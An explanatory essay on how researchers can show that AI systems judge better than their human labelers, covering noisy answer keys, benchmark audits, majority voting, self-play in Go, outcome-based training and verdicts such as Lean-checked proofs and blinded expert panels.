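# How machines were shown to judge better than their human labelers, and whether ethics allows the same test

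## Why agreement with labelers cannot show that a machine is better

Many artificial-intelligence systems learn from examples that people have labeled. Someone looks at an X-ray, a product review or a position in the board game Go and records an answer. Developers train a program to match these answers, then test it on other examples that people also labeled. This works well while the program is worse than its labelers. Once the program may be better, either side could be wrong when they disagree, but every disagreement still lowers the program's score.

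In chess, Go and some branches of medicine, researchers have settled disagreements between machines and experts by using an outcome that neither controls, such as the result of a game or a cancer that appears later. The question of who is right is pressing in ethics because developers also grade the moral judgments of language models (the programs behind chatbots) against people's answers. Ethics has no obvious equivalent of a game result or a later diagnosis to show when those people were wrong.

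### An exam question with a wrong answer key

In October 1980 some 830,000 American high-school students took the Educational Testing Service's (ETS) Preliminary Scholastic Aptitude Test. One mathematics question showed two pyramids, one with a triangular base and one with a square base, whose triangular faces were all equilateral and the same size. Students had to say how many faces would stay exposed if the pyramids were joined so that a triangle of one exactly covered a triangle of the other. ETS's answer was seven, because the pyramids have nine faces between them and the join hides two. Daniel Lowen, a 17-year-old from Florida, answered five. Time's *Crumbling the Pyramids* reports that he was sure he was right and made a model to prove it. In two places, a face of one pyramid lies in the same plane as a face of the other (the angles at the shared edge, about 70.5 and 109.5 degrees,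 add up to 180), so each pair becomes a single face, which leaves five. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Student Finds Third PSAT Answer*, ETS accepted the argument and raised almost 250,000 scores.

In this episode, "seven" was a label, an answer that a person attaches to a case and that others then use for training or grading. The examiners who attached it were labelers, a word that covers both experts and casual annotators. ETS scored every paper against the key, which made the key its reference standard, meaning whatever counts as the right answer in a given comparison. A reference standard may itself be a human opinion. The US Food and Drug Administration uses the term more strictly, for the best available method of establishing whether a condition is present, but its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) adds that opinion and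 practice in the medical community decide which method that is.

Lowen's model was a verdict, meaning a result independent of both parties that settles which of them was right. If a machine had answered "five", the same model would have shown that it was right. One correct answer would not make the machine superhuman, because "superhuman" here means better than the best available human judges on a stated task, by a stated reference standard, and one question is hardly a task.

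In *Pyramid Power*, Wainer (1981) examined the responses of almost 830,000 examinees and concluded that even detailed statistical analysis would have given no clue to the mistake in the answer key. If able students share the examiners' oversight, they choose the keyed answer, and the data make a wrong key look correct. The error came to light because ETS had just begun to let students see the answers, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Daniel in the examiners' den* points out.

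A verdict can only settle a question that is precise enough to have one answer, and the pyramid question was not. A Harvard graduate student later found a reading on which the answer is eight, with one pyramid placed inside the other. An ETS spokesman told The Harvard Crimson that this answer was also correct and that ETS would not revise the scores again.

### The arithmetic of a key that is right 90% of the time

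Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and the labels are right on 900 of them. A judge who never errs agrees with the labels on those 900 and disagrees on the other 100, and so scores 90%.

For judges who do make mistakes, write *q* for the share of correct labels and *a* for the judge's true accuracy. Assume that the judge's errors are independent of the labelers', so that a question the labelers got wrong is no likelier than any other to trip the judge. Judge and label then match when both are right or when both are wrong, since with only two answers on offer two wrong answers must be the same one:

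score = *a* × *q* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *q*)

If the labelers are right 90% of the time, each question has two possible answers, and errors are independent, a judge who is right 95% of the time agrees with the labelers on 86% of questions (85.5% where both are right and 0.5% where both are wrong). A second human who is as accurate as the labelers agrees with them on 82% (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong).

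A program that has learned to reproduce the labels, mistakes included, can score 100% for agreement with the labelers. Its true accuracy is 90% at best, because only 90% of the labels are correct.

| Judge | True accuracy | Score against the labels | Disputes with the labels, per 1,000 | Judge right | Label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 90% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Better judge, independent errors | 95% | 86% | 140 | 95 | 45 |
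| Second human, independent errors | 90% | 82% | 180 | 90 | 90 |
| Complete copyist | 90% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody can score above 90% on this test without repeating some of the labelers' mistakes. A machine that scores 95% must have matched at least 50 of the 100 wrong labels. A score below 90% is compatible with a wide range of true accuracies. A judge who scores 86% could be right anywhere from 76% of the time, if they repeat all 100 wrong labels, to 96% of the time, if they repeat none.

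So the perfect judge is marked wrong on every question where it improves on the labelers. A longer test does not help, since a million labels of the same quality would give the same 90%, only more precisely. The FDA describes the same problem for new diagnostic tests. Agreement with an imperfect comparison method will be poor if the new test is better, but it may also be poor because the new test is bad, and there is "no statistical solution" to telling which. The last two columns of the table distinguish these cases, but filling them in requires a source of truth other than the labels.

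### Right answers scored as mistakes

The effect can be very large. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists rechecked six benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an answer key. Of 308 recorded model errors, they traced 194 to a defective question or reference solution, 95 to the grader and only 19 to the model. One grading program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had √6·P/18, which is the same number. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions by domain experts, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after correction, but the two scores come from different question sets because the audit removed 86 of the 202 questions.

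FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted, is a similar case in mathematics. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that the research group behind it first estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) documents a revised edition that addressed errors in 42%. Scores rose across the board and the ranking of the models hardly changed, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A faulty answer key may therefore still rank machines correctly while hiding how close the best machines come to the people who wrote it, or how far they surpass them.

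Programming benchmarks grade submitted code by running tests, but people write those tests and can make mistakes in them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one model had failed to solve consistently. Of these, 59.4% had material flaws in the tests or the problem description. One problem's tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned, so many valid solutions failed. The rate for the whole benchmark is presumably lower, because OpenAI chose problems that a model struggled with.

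Audits of this kind miss errors that the model shares with the labels. On four of the six physics benchmarks, the auditors examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol disagreed with the answer key, so they did not check any where the model agreed with a wrong key. The FDA warns against estimating a test's accuracy from disputed cases alone, because two methods can agree and both be wrong, and it asks for a check on at least some of the agreed cases. In the worked example, the better judge shares five wrong answers with the labels, while the copyist shares a hundred, none of which an audit of disputes would find.

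### When a machine beats the human score

Outside a made-up example, nobody knows how often the labels are right. Researchers can observe only how often labelers agree with each other, and many have judged machines against that rate. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on how well a classifier can perform.

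In the worked example, that bound would be 82%, the rate at which two humans agree. Both the perfect judge and the copyist beat it. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024), a study of software that sorts recordings of the brain's electrical activity into normal and abnormal, gives a real example of a copyist. It reports that the usual ceiling of agreement between raters did not hold on one well-known collection. Its explanation is that a single team had labeled the recordings, and a model can learn to replicate one team's judgment.

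Agreement between humans does not show how accurate they are either. On yes-or-no questions, two equally accurate judges with independent errors agree 82% of the time whether each is right 90% of the time or 10% of the time.

*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the answer key is a majority vote, an expert's expected score equals the share of experts who side with the majority. If six in ten do, an expert's chance of scoring 80 or more out of 100 is under two in 100,000, but if nine in ten do, it is 99%. When experts split evenly on a yes-or-no question, an expert does no better on average than a coin flip.

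A test of this on chest X-rays used the votes of five radiologists as the key and compared three other radiologists with AI models. One task was to spot support devices in the image. On X-rays where the five agreed, the competing radiologists scored 0.98 on F1, a standard accuracy measure, and two leading models trailed them by more than 0.22. On X-rays where the five split three to two, and the key was therefore least trustworthy, the radiologists fell to 0.72 while four models scored higher, at about 0.76.

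In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2021) tried to show from agreement data alone that a machine is better than its labelers. If labelers tend to be right on the same questions, their average accuracy is at most the square root of their average rate of agreement, or about 90.6% for 82% agreement (strictly, this holds for a large pool of labelers). The machine's accuracy is at least its rate of agreement with the pooled human labels, provided that where the pooled label is wrong, the machine gives the true answer more often than any particular wrong one. If the machine's lower bound is above the labelers' upper bound, the machine is better than the average labeler. On these assumptions, several models for classifying sentiment and for judging whether one sentence follows from another were superhuman with high probability.

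The theorem is sound, but nobody can check its proviso about the machine without knowing the right answers to the questions that the labelers got wrong. Take a large pool of labelers who are all right on 700 questions, while on the other 300 three in five of them share a misconception. On average they are right 82% of the time. Pairs of them agree on 85.6% of comparisons, which puts the upper bound on their accuracy at 92.5%. A machine that copies the majority scores 100% and passes, but it is right on only 70% of the questions, which is worse than the average labeler. It passes because it breaks the proviso. Xu and colleagues also use "superhuman" to mean better than the average annotator, which is a lower bar than beating the best available judges.

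### Three claims that people confuse

The weakest finding used to support a claim that a machine "outperforms experts" is that it agrees with experts more than they agree with each other. *MedSkillAudit* (2026), which tested an automated audit of add-on skills for medical research agents, found an agreement of 0.449 between the system and the expert consensus, against 0.300 between the experts. The uncertainty range for the system's figure, 0.250 to 0.610, includes the experts' 0.300. The experts gave exactly the same rating as each other 37.3% of the time, while the system exactly matched their consensus rating 29.3% of the time.

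The comparison also favors the machine when it is scored against a consensus and the humans are scored against each other, because a consensus is easier to agree with than a person. In the worked example, a machine with the same 90% accuracy as each human agrees with any one of them 82% of the time. A majority vote of three such humans with independent errors is right 97.2% of the time, and the same machine agrees with that majority on 87.8% of questions. This is higher than the 82% rate at which two humans agree with each other, although the machine is no more accurate than either of them. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) also found that results can vary significantly with which expert serves as the benchmark.

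Agreement among machines cannot show that a machine is better either. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), experts and three AI systems assessed comments from reviews of scientific papers. On whether a comment was significant, the AI systems agreed with humans at 0.43 to 0.55, about the same as the human-to-human level of 0.44, and with one another at 0.83 to 0.88. The AI systems apparently shared a standard of their own, but the agreement figures cannot show whether it was better than the humans' standard.

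In other tests, experts preferred the machine's answer when they saw it beside a human one. How much this shows depends on what the experts can check. Examiners who believed the answer was "seven" would presumably have preferred it to "five" without an explanation, repeating their own mistake. ETS changed its mind when Lowen supported his answer with a model. But people also prefer answers because they are fluent or thorough, and a count of preferences does not separate those reasons from correctness.

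To show that a machine is better than experts, we have to show that it is right where they are wrong. This requires knowing the correct answers in the disputed cases. For chess positions with few pieces, a complete table of results can provide them. In medicine, they have to be established from biopsies, follow-up and sometimes further opinion. Checked against such answers, the better judge is right in 95 of its 140 disagreements with the labels, while the second human is right in 90 of 180.

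## How a system can come to exceed the people who labeled its data

The worked example assumed a judge better than the labelers but did not explain how a program that learns from their answers could become one. Such a program might cancel out individual labelers' mistakes, practice a task whose rules determine the winner, or learn from actual outcomes instead of experts' judgments. These methods remove different errors, so knowing a system's training method helps predict where it will beat its labelers and where it will repeat their mistakes.

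### Averaging out independent mistakes

Suppose five labelers answer yes-or-no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right whenever three, four or all five of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.2048 + 0.4096 + 0.3277 ≈ 0.942

The majority is right about 94% of the time, although no labeler in the group is right more than 80% of the time. A program that learns to give the majority answer is therefore more accurate than any of its labelers. With 25 such labelers, the majority would almost never be wrong.

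If all five get the same questions wrong, the majority is right 80% of the time, just like each of its members. Real groups usually fall in between. Suppose the five share a misconception that makes them all wrong on 10% of the questions, and they make independent mistakes on the rest, so that each is still right 80% of the time overall. Their majority is then right 89% of the time. With the same misconception, the majority of a thousand labelers would be right at most 90% of the time.

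A misconception can make the majority wrong even if only some labelers share it. In the earlier example of a large pool of labelers, three in five was enough. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that, as a group grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the chance that shared circumstances make each member more likely to be wrong than right. Milder correlation still lets the majority converge on the truth, but it makes extra voters much less useful. At a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of a thousand voters is about as variable as that of ten independent ones.

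Skilled people share errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) examined the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of people forecast world events. Among the most accurate tenth of forecasters, all three members of a trio were wrong on 2.95% of questions, about 20 times the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent. Forecasters on the same team, who saw each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. Those who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, but the result suggests that when labelers confer before they answer, a program can average out fewer of their errors.

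Polling machines instead of people does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from giving weak models an equal vote. Still, at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including most of those the vote got wrong.

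### Chess models that outplay the players they copy

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested averaging on chess. The researchers trained programs similar to language models to predict the next move in human games from the online server Lichess. Each program was trained only on games by players rated below a set limit of 1000, 1300 or 1500. The programs received the moves as text, with no board, no rules and no information about which moves were good.

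Such a program gives every possible next move a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, and near zero it almost always picks the likeliest one. Imagine a position in which 40% of players would rescue an attacked queen and the other 60% would scatter over a dozen worse moves. A program that imitates these players faithfully would lose the queen 60% of the time at a temperature of 1. Near zero, it would almost always rescue the queen, because no single worse move is as common as the rescue.

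Zhang and colleagues proved that under their assumptions, which include equal weight for every expert, a model that perfectly imitates the experts cannot outscore the best of them at a temperature of 1. Its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, which cannot exceed the best expert's score. At a lower temperature, the model favors the experts' most common choices, as in a vote, and can outscore the best expert.

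The experiments agreed with the theory for the two weaker groups. At a temperature of 0.001, the programs trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at around 1500, measured over 300 games each against the chess engine Stockfish. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions. By Stockfish's estimate, the lower temperature raised the 1000 program's chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This is what one would expect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally blunder, each in different positions.

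The program trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays roughly like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that 1500-rated players do not differ from 2000-rated players in this way. In positions common enough to compare, the higher-rated groups' moves varied less. This fits the explanation, but there were only three programs, and the comparison leaves out most middlegame positions because they hardly ever recur.

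Neither successful program was superhuman. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, put the average player's rating at about 1500, so the programs had improved from weak to average. Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert. Averaging made the programs more consistent at choosing moves that many of the players already chose.

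### Selecting and combining what different labelers know

A vote wastes expertise when only a few labelers understand a question. If a hundred people comment on a point of law and three of them are lawyers, the other ninety-seven can outvote them. A program can do better than the vote if lawyers wrote most of the text about law in its training data. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They trained language models on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about a fictional world, so the models could not have learned the facts elsewhere.

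The first experiment tested plain averaging. When 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts, the model trained on their answers got over 80% of questions right. This was possible even though each expert's accuracy was far below one half, because the questions had many possible answers. The experts' wrong answers were spread across these, so the correct answer could still be the most common when only a fifth of the experts gave it.

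Next, they gave each expert areas of expertise. Even when an expert knew only 1% of the facts, a model trained on enough experts came close to perfect accuracy, provided that the experts wrote mainly about what they knew. This lets a model avoid a misconception that most labelers share, but only if some labelers don't share it and write about the subject more than the others do.

The hardest test used questions that no single expert could answer. For example, a question might ask where a company's founder was born, when one expert knew who the founder was and another knew where that person was born. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it answered over 60% correctly. It thus produced correct answers that none of its sources had, but it did so by combining facts that the sources had right.

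A program that has learned from both good and bad labelers can also have abilities that its answers don't show. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a chess program that predicts what a human of a given rating would play. The researchers chose positions where it blundered when imitating weak players but found the best move when imitating strong ones. Retraining only its final layer raised the share of best moves at the weakest setting from 14.4% to 82.8%. Maia-2 had learned from strong players too, and the researchers used its predictions for them as the correct answers. The experiment therefore shows that a program imitating weak players can retain what it learned from strong ones, but not that it can surpass them.

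### Search and self-play

To surpass the best players, a Go program needs something other than their moves to correct it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, used the result of the game. DeepMind first trained a neural network on 30 million positions from human games, until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward, here +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated humans.

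AlphaGo also searched before each move, playing out many possible continuations with one network to suggest moves and another to estimate who would win. The network trained to imitate human games gave the search better candidate moves than the stronger self-trained network did, presumably because humans consider a wider range of promising moves. The full system beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in 2016, according to DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page.

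Its successor AlphaGo Zero used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started with a network that played at random and repeated a loop:

1. The program plays against itself. For each move, it runs 1,600 simulated continuations, which usually lead to a stronger choice than the network's first suggestion.
2. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
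3. Training adjusts the network so that its first suggestions come closer to the moves the search preferred, and its estimates of who is winning come closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network guides the next round of searches, which makes them stronger in turn.

After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute its strength to no longer being limited by human knowledge. But the new program also had a better network, so the score does not isolate the effect of removing that limit. In a separate comparison, two changes to the network's design each added about 600 points on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

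Two other comparisons are more informative. After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had a similar design but used human data. The researchers also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting to learn. Grading the two systems by how well they agreed with human players would therefore have favored the weaker one.

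Self-play works where a computer can simulate the consequences of a move and apply an exact rule to the result. Software that checks every step of a formal proof does the equivalent in mathematics. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes how DeepMind's AlphaProof started from around 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with such a checker. Silver has since founded Ineffable Intelligence, which investors valued at $5 billion in April 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Outside games and proofs, people still have to choose the reward.

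### Training on what happened

When developers can't simulate the consequences of a decision, they can sometimes wait to see them. Training on outcomes means replacing the expert's answer with a record of what later happened, or of what someone other than the expert observed. For example, a program given an X-ray can be trained to predict the patient's later diagnosis instead of the radiologist's reading. In a study of knee X-rays, researchers trained a program to predict the pain that patients reported instead of doctors' grades.

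Suppose scans of a thousand patients show a faint pattern that every radiologist considers harmless, but 300 of the patients later fall ill. A program trained on the radiologists' labels will learn that the pattern is harmless, and labels from more radiologists won't correct the error, because they all share it. If the program is trained on the patients' outcomes instead, it can learn that the pattern carries a 30% risk.

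*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?* makes the same point with the sixteenth-century astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of the planets for years without finding the laws of their motion. A program that had to predict each entry in Brahe's journal would do better the more of those laws it learned, because the planets' positions, not his opinions, determined what he wrote down. If the program had to predict Brahe's explanation of the planets' movements instead, the best answer would be his mistaken theory. The argument shows only that a program could surpass the people who produced its data. According to the same page, language models trained on orbits have so far failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

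The useful distinction is between records of events and records of judgments, whether the data comes from machines or people. In Silver and Sutton's example, an expert who rates a cake recipe is judging it in advance, while someone who eats the cake and reports whether it was tasty is supplying an outcome. They argue that a system trained on advance judgments cannot discover a better strategy that its human raters fail to appreciate.

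A system can also be trained on the wrong outcome. Silver and Sutton suggest training a health assistant on signals such as resting heart rate and hours of sleep, but a program could improve both without making anyone healthier. They propose letting users' feedback adjust the mix of signals, so human judgment again decides what counts as success. A system trained on outcomes can surpass experts at predicting or producing the recorded outcome. Whether that makes it better at the experts' actual job depends on how well that outcome reflects the job.

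Self-play and training on outcomes both need a verdict on the system's performance while it is learning, not just when it is tested afterwards. Averaging the labelers' answers needs no such verdict, so it can be used in any field where people give answers, but it cannot remove an error that all the labelers share, whether medical or moral.

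## Choosing what will settle the disagreement: kinds of ground truth

Researchers often call the reference standard the ground truth, whether it is a mathematical proof or a show of hands. A fair comparison between a machine and an expert takes four steps:

1. Decide what will count as the verdict before seeing any results.
2. Give both parties the same cases and collect those on which they disagree.
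3. Hide who gave which answer from anyone who has to apply the verdict.
4. Count how often each was right.

Researchers who choose the standard for settling disagreements after seeing them can pick, knowingly or not, the one that favors their side. When people apply the standard, it matters to hide where each answer came from, because they may trust a colleague more than a program, or the reverse.

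### Counting the disputed cases

Suppose a machine and an expert answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. They disagree on 80, and the verdict favors the machine in 55 of these and the expert in 25. If the two were equally good, each dispute would be like a coin toss. The machine would win about 40, give or take 4.5 (one standard deviation). It won 15 more than that, which is

z = (55 − 25) / √(55 + 25) = 30 / 8.94 ≈ 3.4

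standard deviations. Two equally good judges would produce a split this uneven about once in a thousand comparisons. Statisticians call this calculation McNemar's test.

The formula leaves out the 920 agreements because two judges who give the same answer to a yes-or-no question are either both right or both wrong. If they are both right on *r* of the 920, the machine has *r* + 55 correct answers and the expert has *r* + 25, so the machine leads by 30 whatever *r* is. Their accuracies could be 97.5% and 94.5%, or 55.5% and 52.5%. Researchers who only want to know which judge is better therefore don't need to establish the truth in those 920 cases.

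The total number of cases does affect how much the difference matters. Here the machine is three percentage points more accurate, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. If the same 80 disputes had come from 100,000 cases, z would still be 3.4, but the machine would be only 0.03 points more accurate.

The count treats all errors alike. If the machine's 55 wins concern trivial matters and the expert's 25 concern fatal ones, most people would prefer the expert, so researchers should decide beforehand whether to give some errors more weight. The calculation also assumes that the disputes are independent, but forty wins that all come from one misunderstanding are closer to one piece of evidence than to forty. When a question has more than two possible answers, both the machine and the expert can be wrong, and those cases count for neither.

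Verdicts can also be wrong, and random errors make the better judge's lead look smaller. If verdicts pick the wrong party in a random 10% of disputes, the expected split shrinks from 55–25 to 52–28, and z falls to 2.7. Errors that favor one side are more dangerous. If verdicts wrongly favored the expert in 15 of the machine's 55 cases, the machine's clear win would become a 40–40 tie.

### Six kinds of verdict

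The table lists the main kinds of ground truth, from strongest to weakest.

| Kind | What it settles | Cost | Delay | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof or complete solution | Whether a precisely stated claim is true | Often very high to produce, much lower to check | Minutes to days once it exists | The formal statement differs from what people meant, or the checking software has a bug |
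| Contest result | Who won under the rules | Low if computers can play the games | Until the contest ends | It does not show which decisions were right, and a few games can mislead |
| Later event | Whether a prediction came true | Low if someone already keeps records, high if researchers must follow people up | Days to decades | Chance, missing records, or people acting on the prediction |
| Better measurement | A physical fact that both parties inferred from weaker evidence | Often high, and sometimes risky for a patient | Hours to months | The instrument errs, or researchers measure only some cases |
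| Panel adjudication | Which answer better-informed experts accept | Many hours of expert time | Days to months | The panel shares the expert's misconception |
| Plain consensus | What most judges of the same kind think | Low | Hours to weeks | It repeats any error that most of them share |

The ranking mostly reflects how much each kind of ground truth depends on opinion. That dependence ranges from none for a tablebase, which lists the correct result of every chess position with a few given pieces, to total for a consensus. The order is rough. A cancer that appears between two screenings is strong evidence about whether the earlier scan was read correctly, but one patient's recovery is weak evidence that the treatment was right, because patients also recover after bad treatment. A careful panel's opinion of the treatment could be more reliable than the evidence from that recovery.

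### Proofs that a computer checks

Written proofs can settle a question, but Epoch AI describes checking them as extremely labor intensive. The alternative is a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians can write such proofs in Lean, a programming language, and have a computer check them.

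On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The proof, which he made with Anthropic's model Claude, was 17 million lines of Lean code. It came without a readable paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). The next day, the groups that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified that the proof was correct.

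The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how they checked the proof against criteria that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days before the release. The criteria are that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves this statement and not a similar one, and that it does not exploit a bug in Lean. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools compared the theorem it proved with Mathlib's version. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) logs a run of one of them that took less than 28 minutes.

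None of this required anyone to understand the proof. On the day of Alpöge's release, a human author's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis also appeared. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

The formal statement is the weak point of such a verdict. Buzzard gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. One natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well formed, although nobody could prove it. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, some with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of 290 theorems did not state the paper's main result. OpenAI had not claimed that it did,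 but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code could have assumed so.

### Protein models and the measurements behind them

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. In X-ray crystallography, experimenters direct X-rays at a crystal of the protein and compute a map of where its electrons are. They build a model of the atoms that fits the map. This model has long been the reference standard for programs that predict protein shapes, but it is partly a person's interpretation. When a prediction and a model differ, researchers can check which fits the map better.

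CASP is a contest in which research groups predict protein structures that experimenters have not yet published. After the 2020 round, the organizers gave experimenters predictions by DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 for seven structures they had been unable to solve. Kryshtafovych, Moult and colleagues report in *Computational models in the service of X-ray and cryo-electron microscopy structure determination* (2021) that the predictions helped to solve four of these and led another group to improve a structure it had already solved. If AlphaFold 2 had been scored against that group's original model, it would have lost points for details it had right.

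Despite that episode, experiments are generally still more reliable than the predictions. In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*, Terwilliger and colleagues (2024) compared predictions with about a hundred maps. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the predictions averaged 0.56 and the experimenters' models 0.86. Some predictions in which AlphaFold had very high confidence were wrong. The comparison favors the experimenters' models, because people built them to fit such data, but the gap is large. Measurements can therefore show that a machine was right in a particular dispute and that experts are still better overall.

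### MYCIN and the blinded panel

Sometimes nobody can observe the outcome that would settle a dispute. MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics by applying several hundred rules drawn from specialists. Its evaluators could not see how patients would have fared on its advice, because they had received the treatment their own doctors chose.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, used a panel of experts instead. They collected ten treatment plans for each of ten meningitis cases: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and plans from five Stanford specialists, a trainee specialist, a resident doctor and a medical student. Eight infectious-disease experts from outside Stanford judged every plan without knowing who had written it. They rated 65% of MYCIN's plans acceptable, compared with 42.5%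 to 62.5% for the five specialists and 30% for the student.

The student's low score suggests that the panel could tell good plans from bad ones. But MYCIN received 52 favorable ratings out of 80 and the best specialist received 50, and those ratings covered only ten patients. This is good evidence that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists, but hardly any evidence that it was better than the best of them. Panelists also rejected every specialist's plans more than a third of the time, so experts evidently disagreed about what was acceptable. A panel like this can catch one doctor's mistake, but it would have marked MYCIN down for finding a treatment that worked better than the whole profession believed.

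### Auditing answer keys that strong models reject

Answer-key audits apply the same procedure to disputes between models and the people who wrote a test. The simplest audits use the models' answers only to choose which questions to check. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, checked the original materials for every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly according to the key. It found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam and none in two other exams. The other questions it checked were difficult, or depended on an image or another question.

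Harder tests tend to have less accurate answer keys. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. They kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 (in some cases only the worked solution) and could not settle 689. For each revision, two teams of experts independently proposed repairs, and other experts made the final choice. One question was about a method in which a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. It asked how often the larger model would accept if both were the same model. The original answer was less than 100% of the time, because of tiny differences in how the hardware computes, but in theory the rate is exactly 100%. On text-only questions whose wording or answer changed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rose from 14% to 52% after the revisions.

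The error rate depends on which questions auditors examine and what they count as an error. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found a wrong or physically impossible answer in 16 of 99 physics questions from the same exam. Ansari and colleagues discarded a much larger share, but they also counted ambiguous questions as defective. On two other physics benchmarks, they checked every sampled question, not just those where a model's answer disagreed with the key, and found defects in 30 of 50 and 21 of 56. One question asked for an energy but did not specify a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

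Models can also do some of the auditing. Before its revision, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then reviewed the set, and the final share with errors was the 42% mentioned earlier.

*From Small to Large* (2026) describes a more careful design for a set of medical questions. The auditor, Claude Opus 5.5, judged 612 answer keys: 445 from questions on which four leading models disagreed, 107 from questions that all twelve tested models had missed, and 60 chosen at random from those that all twelve had answered correctly. It was not told which group a question belonged to or what any model had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, examined the auditor's 136 objections and upheld 125.

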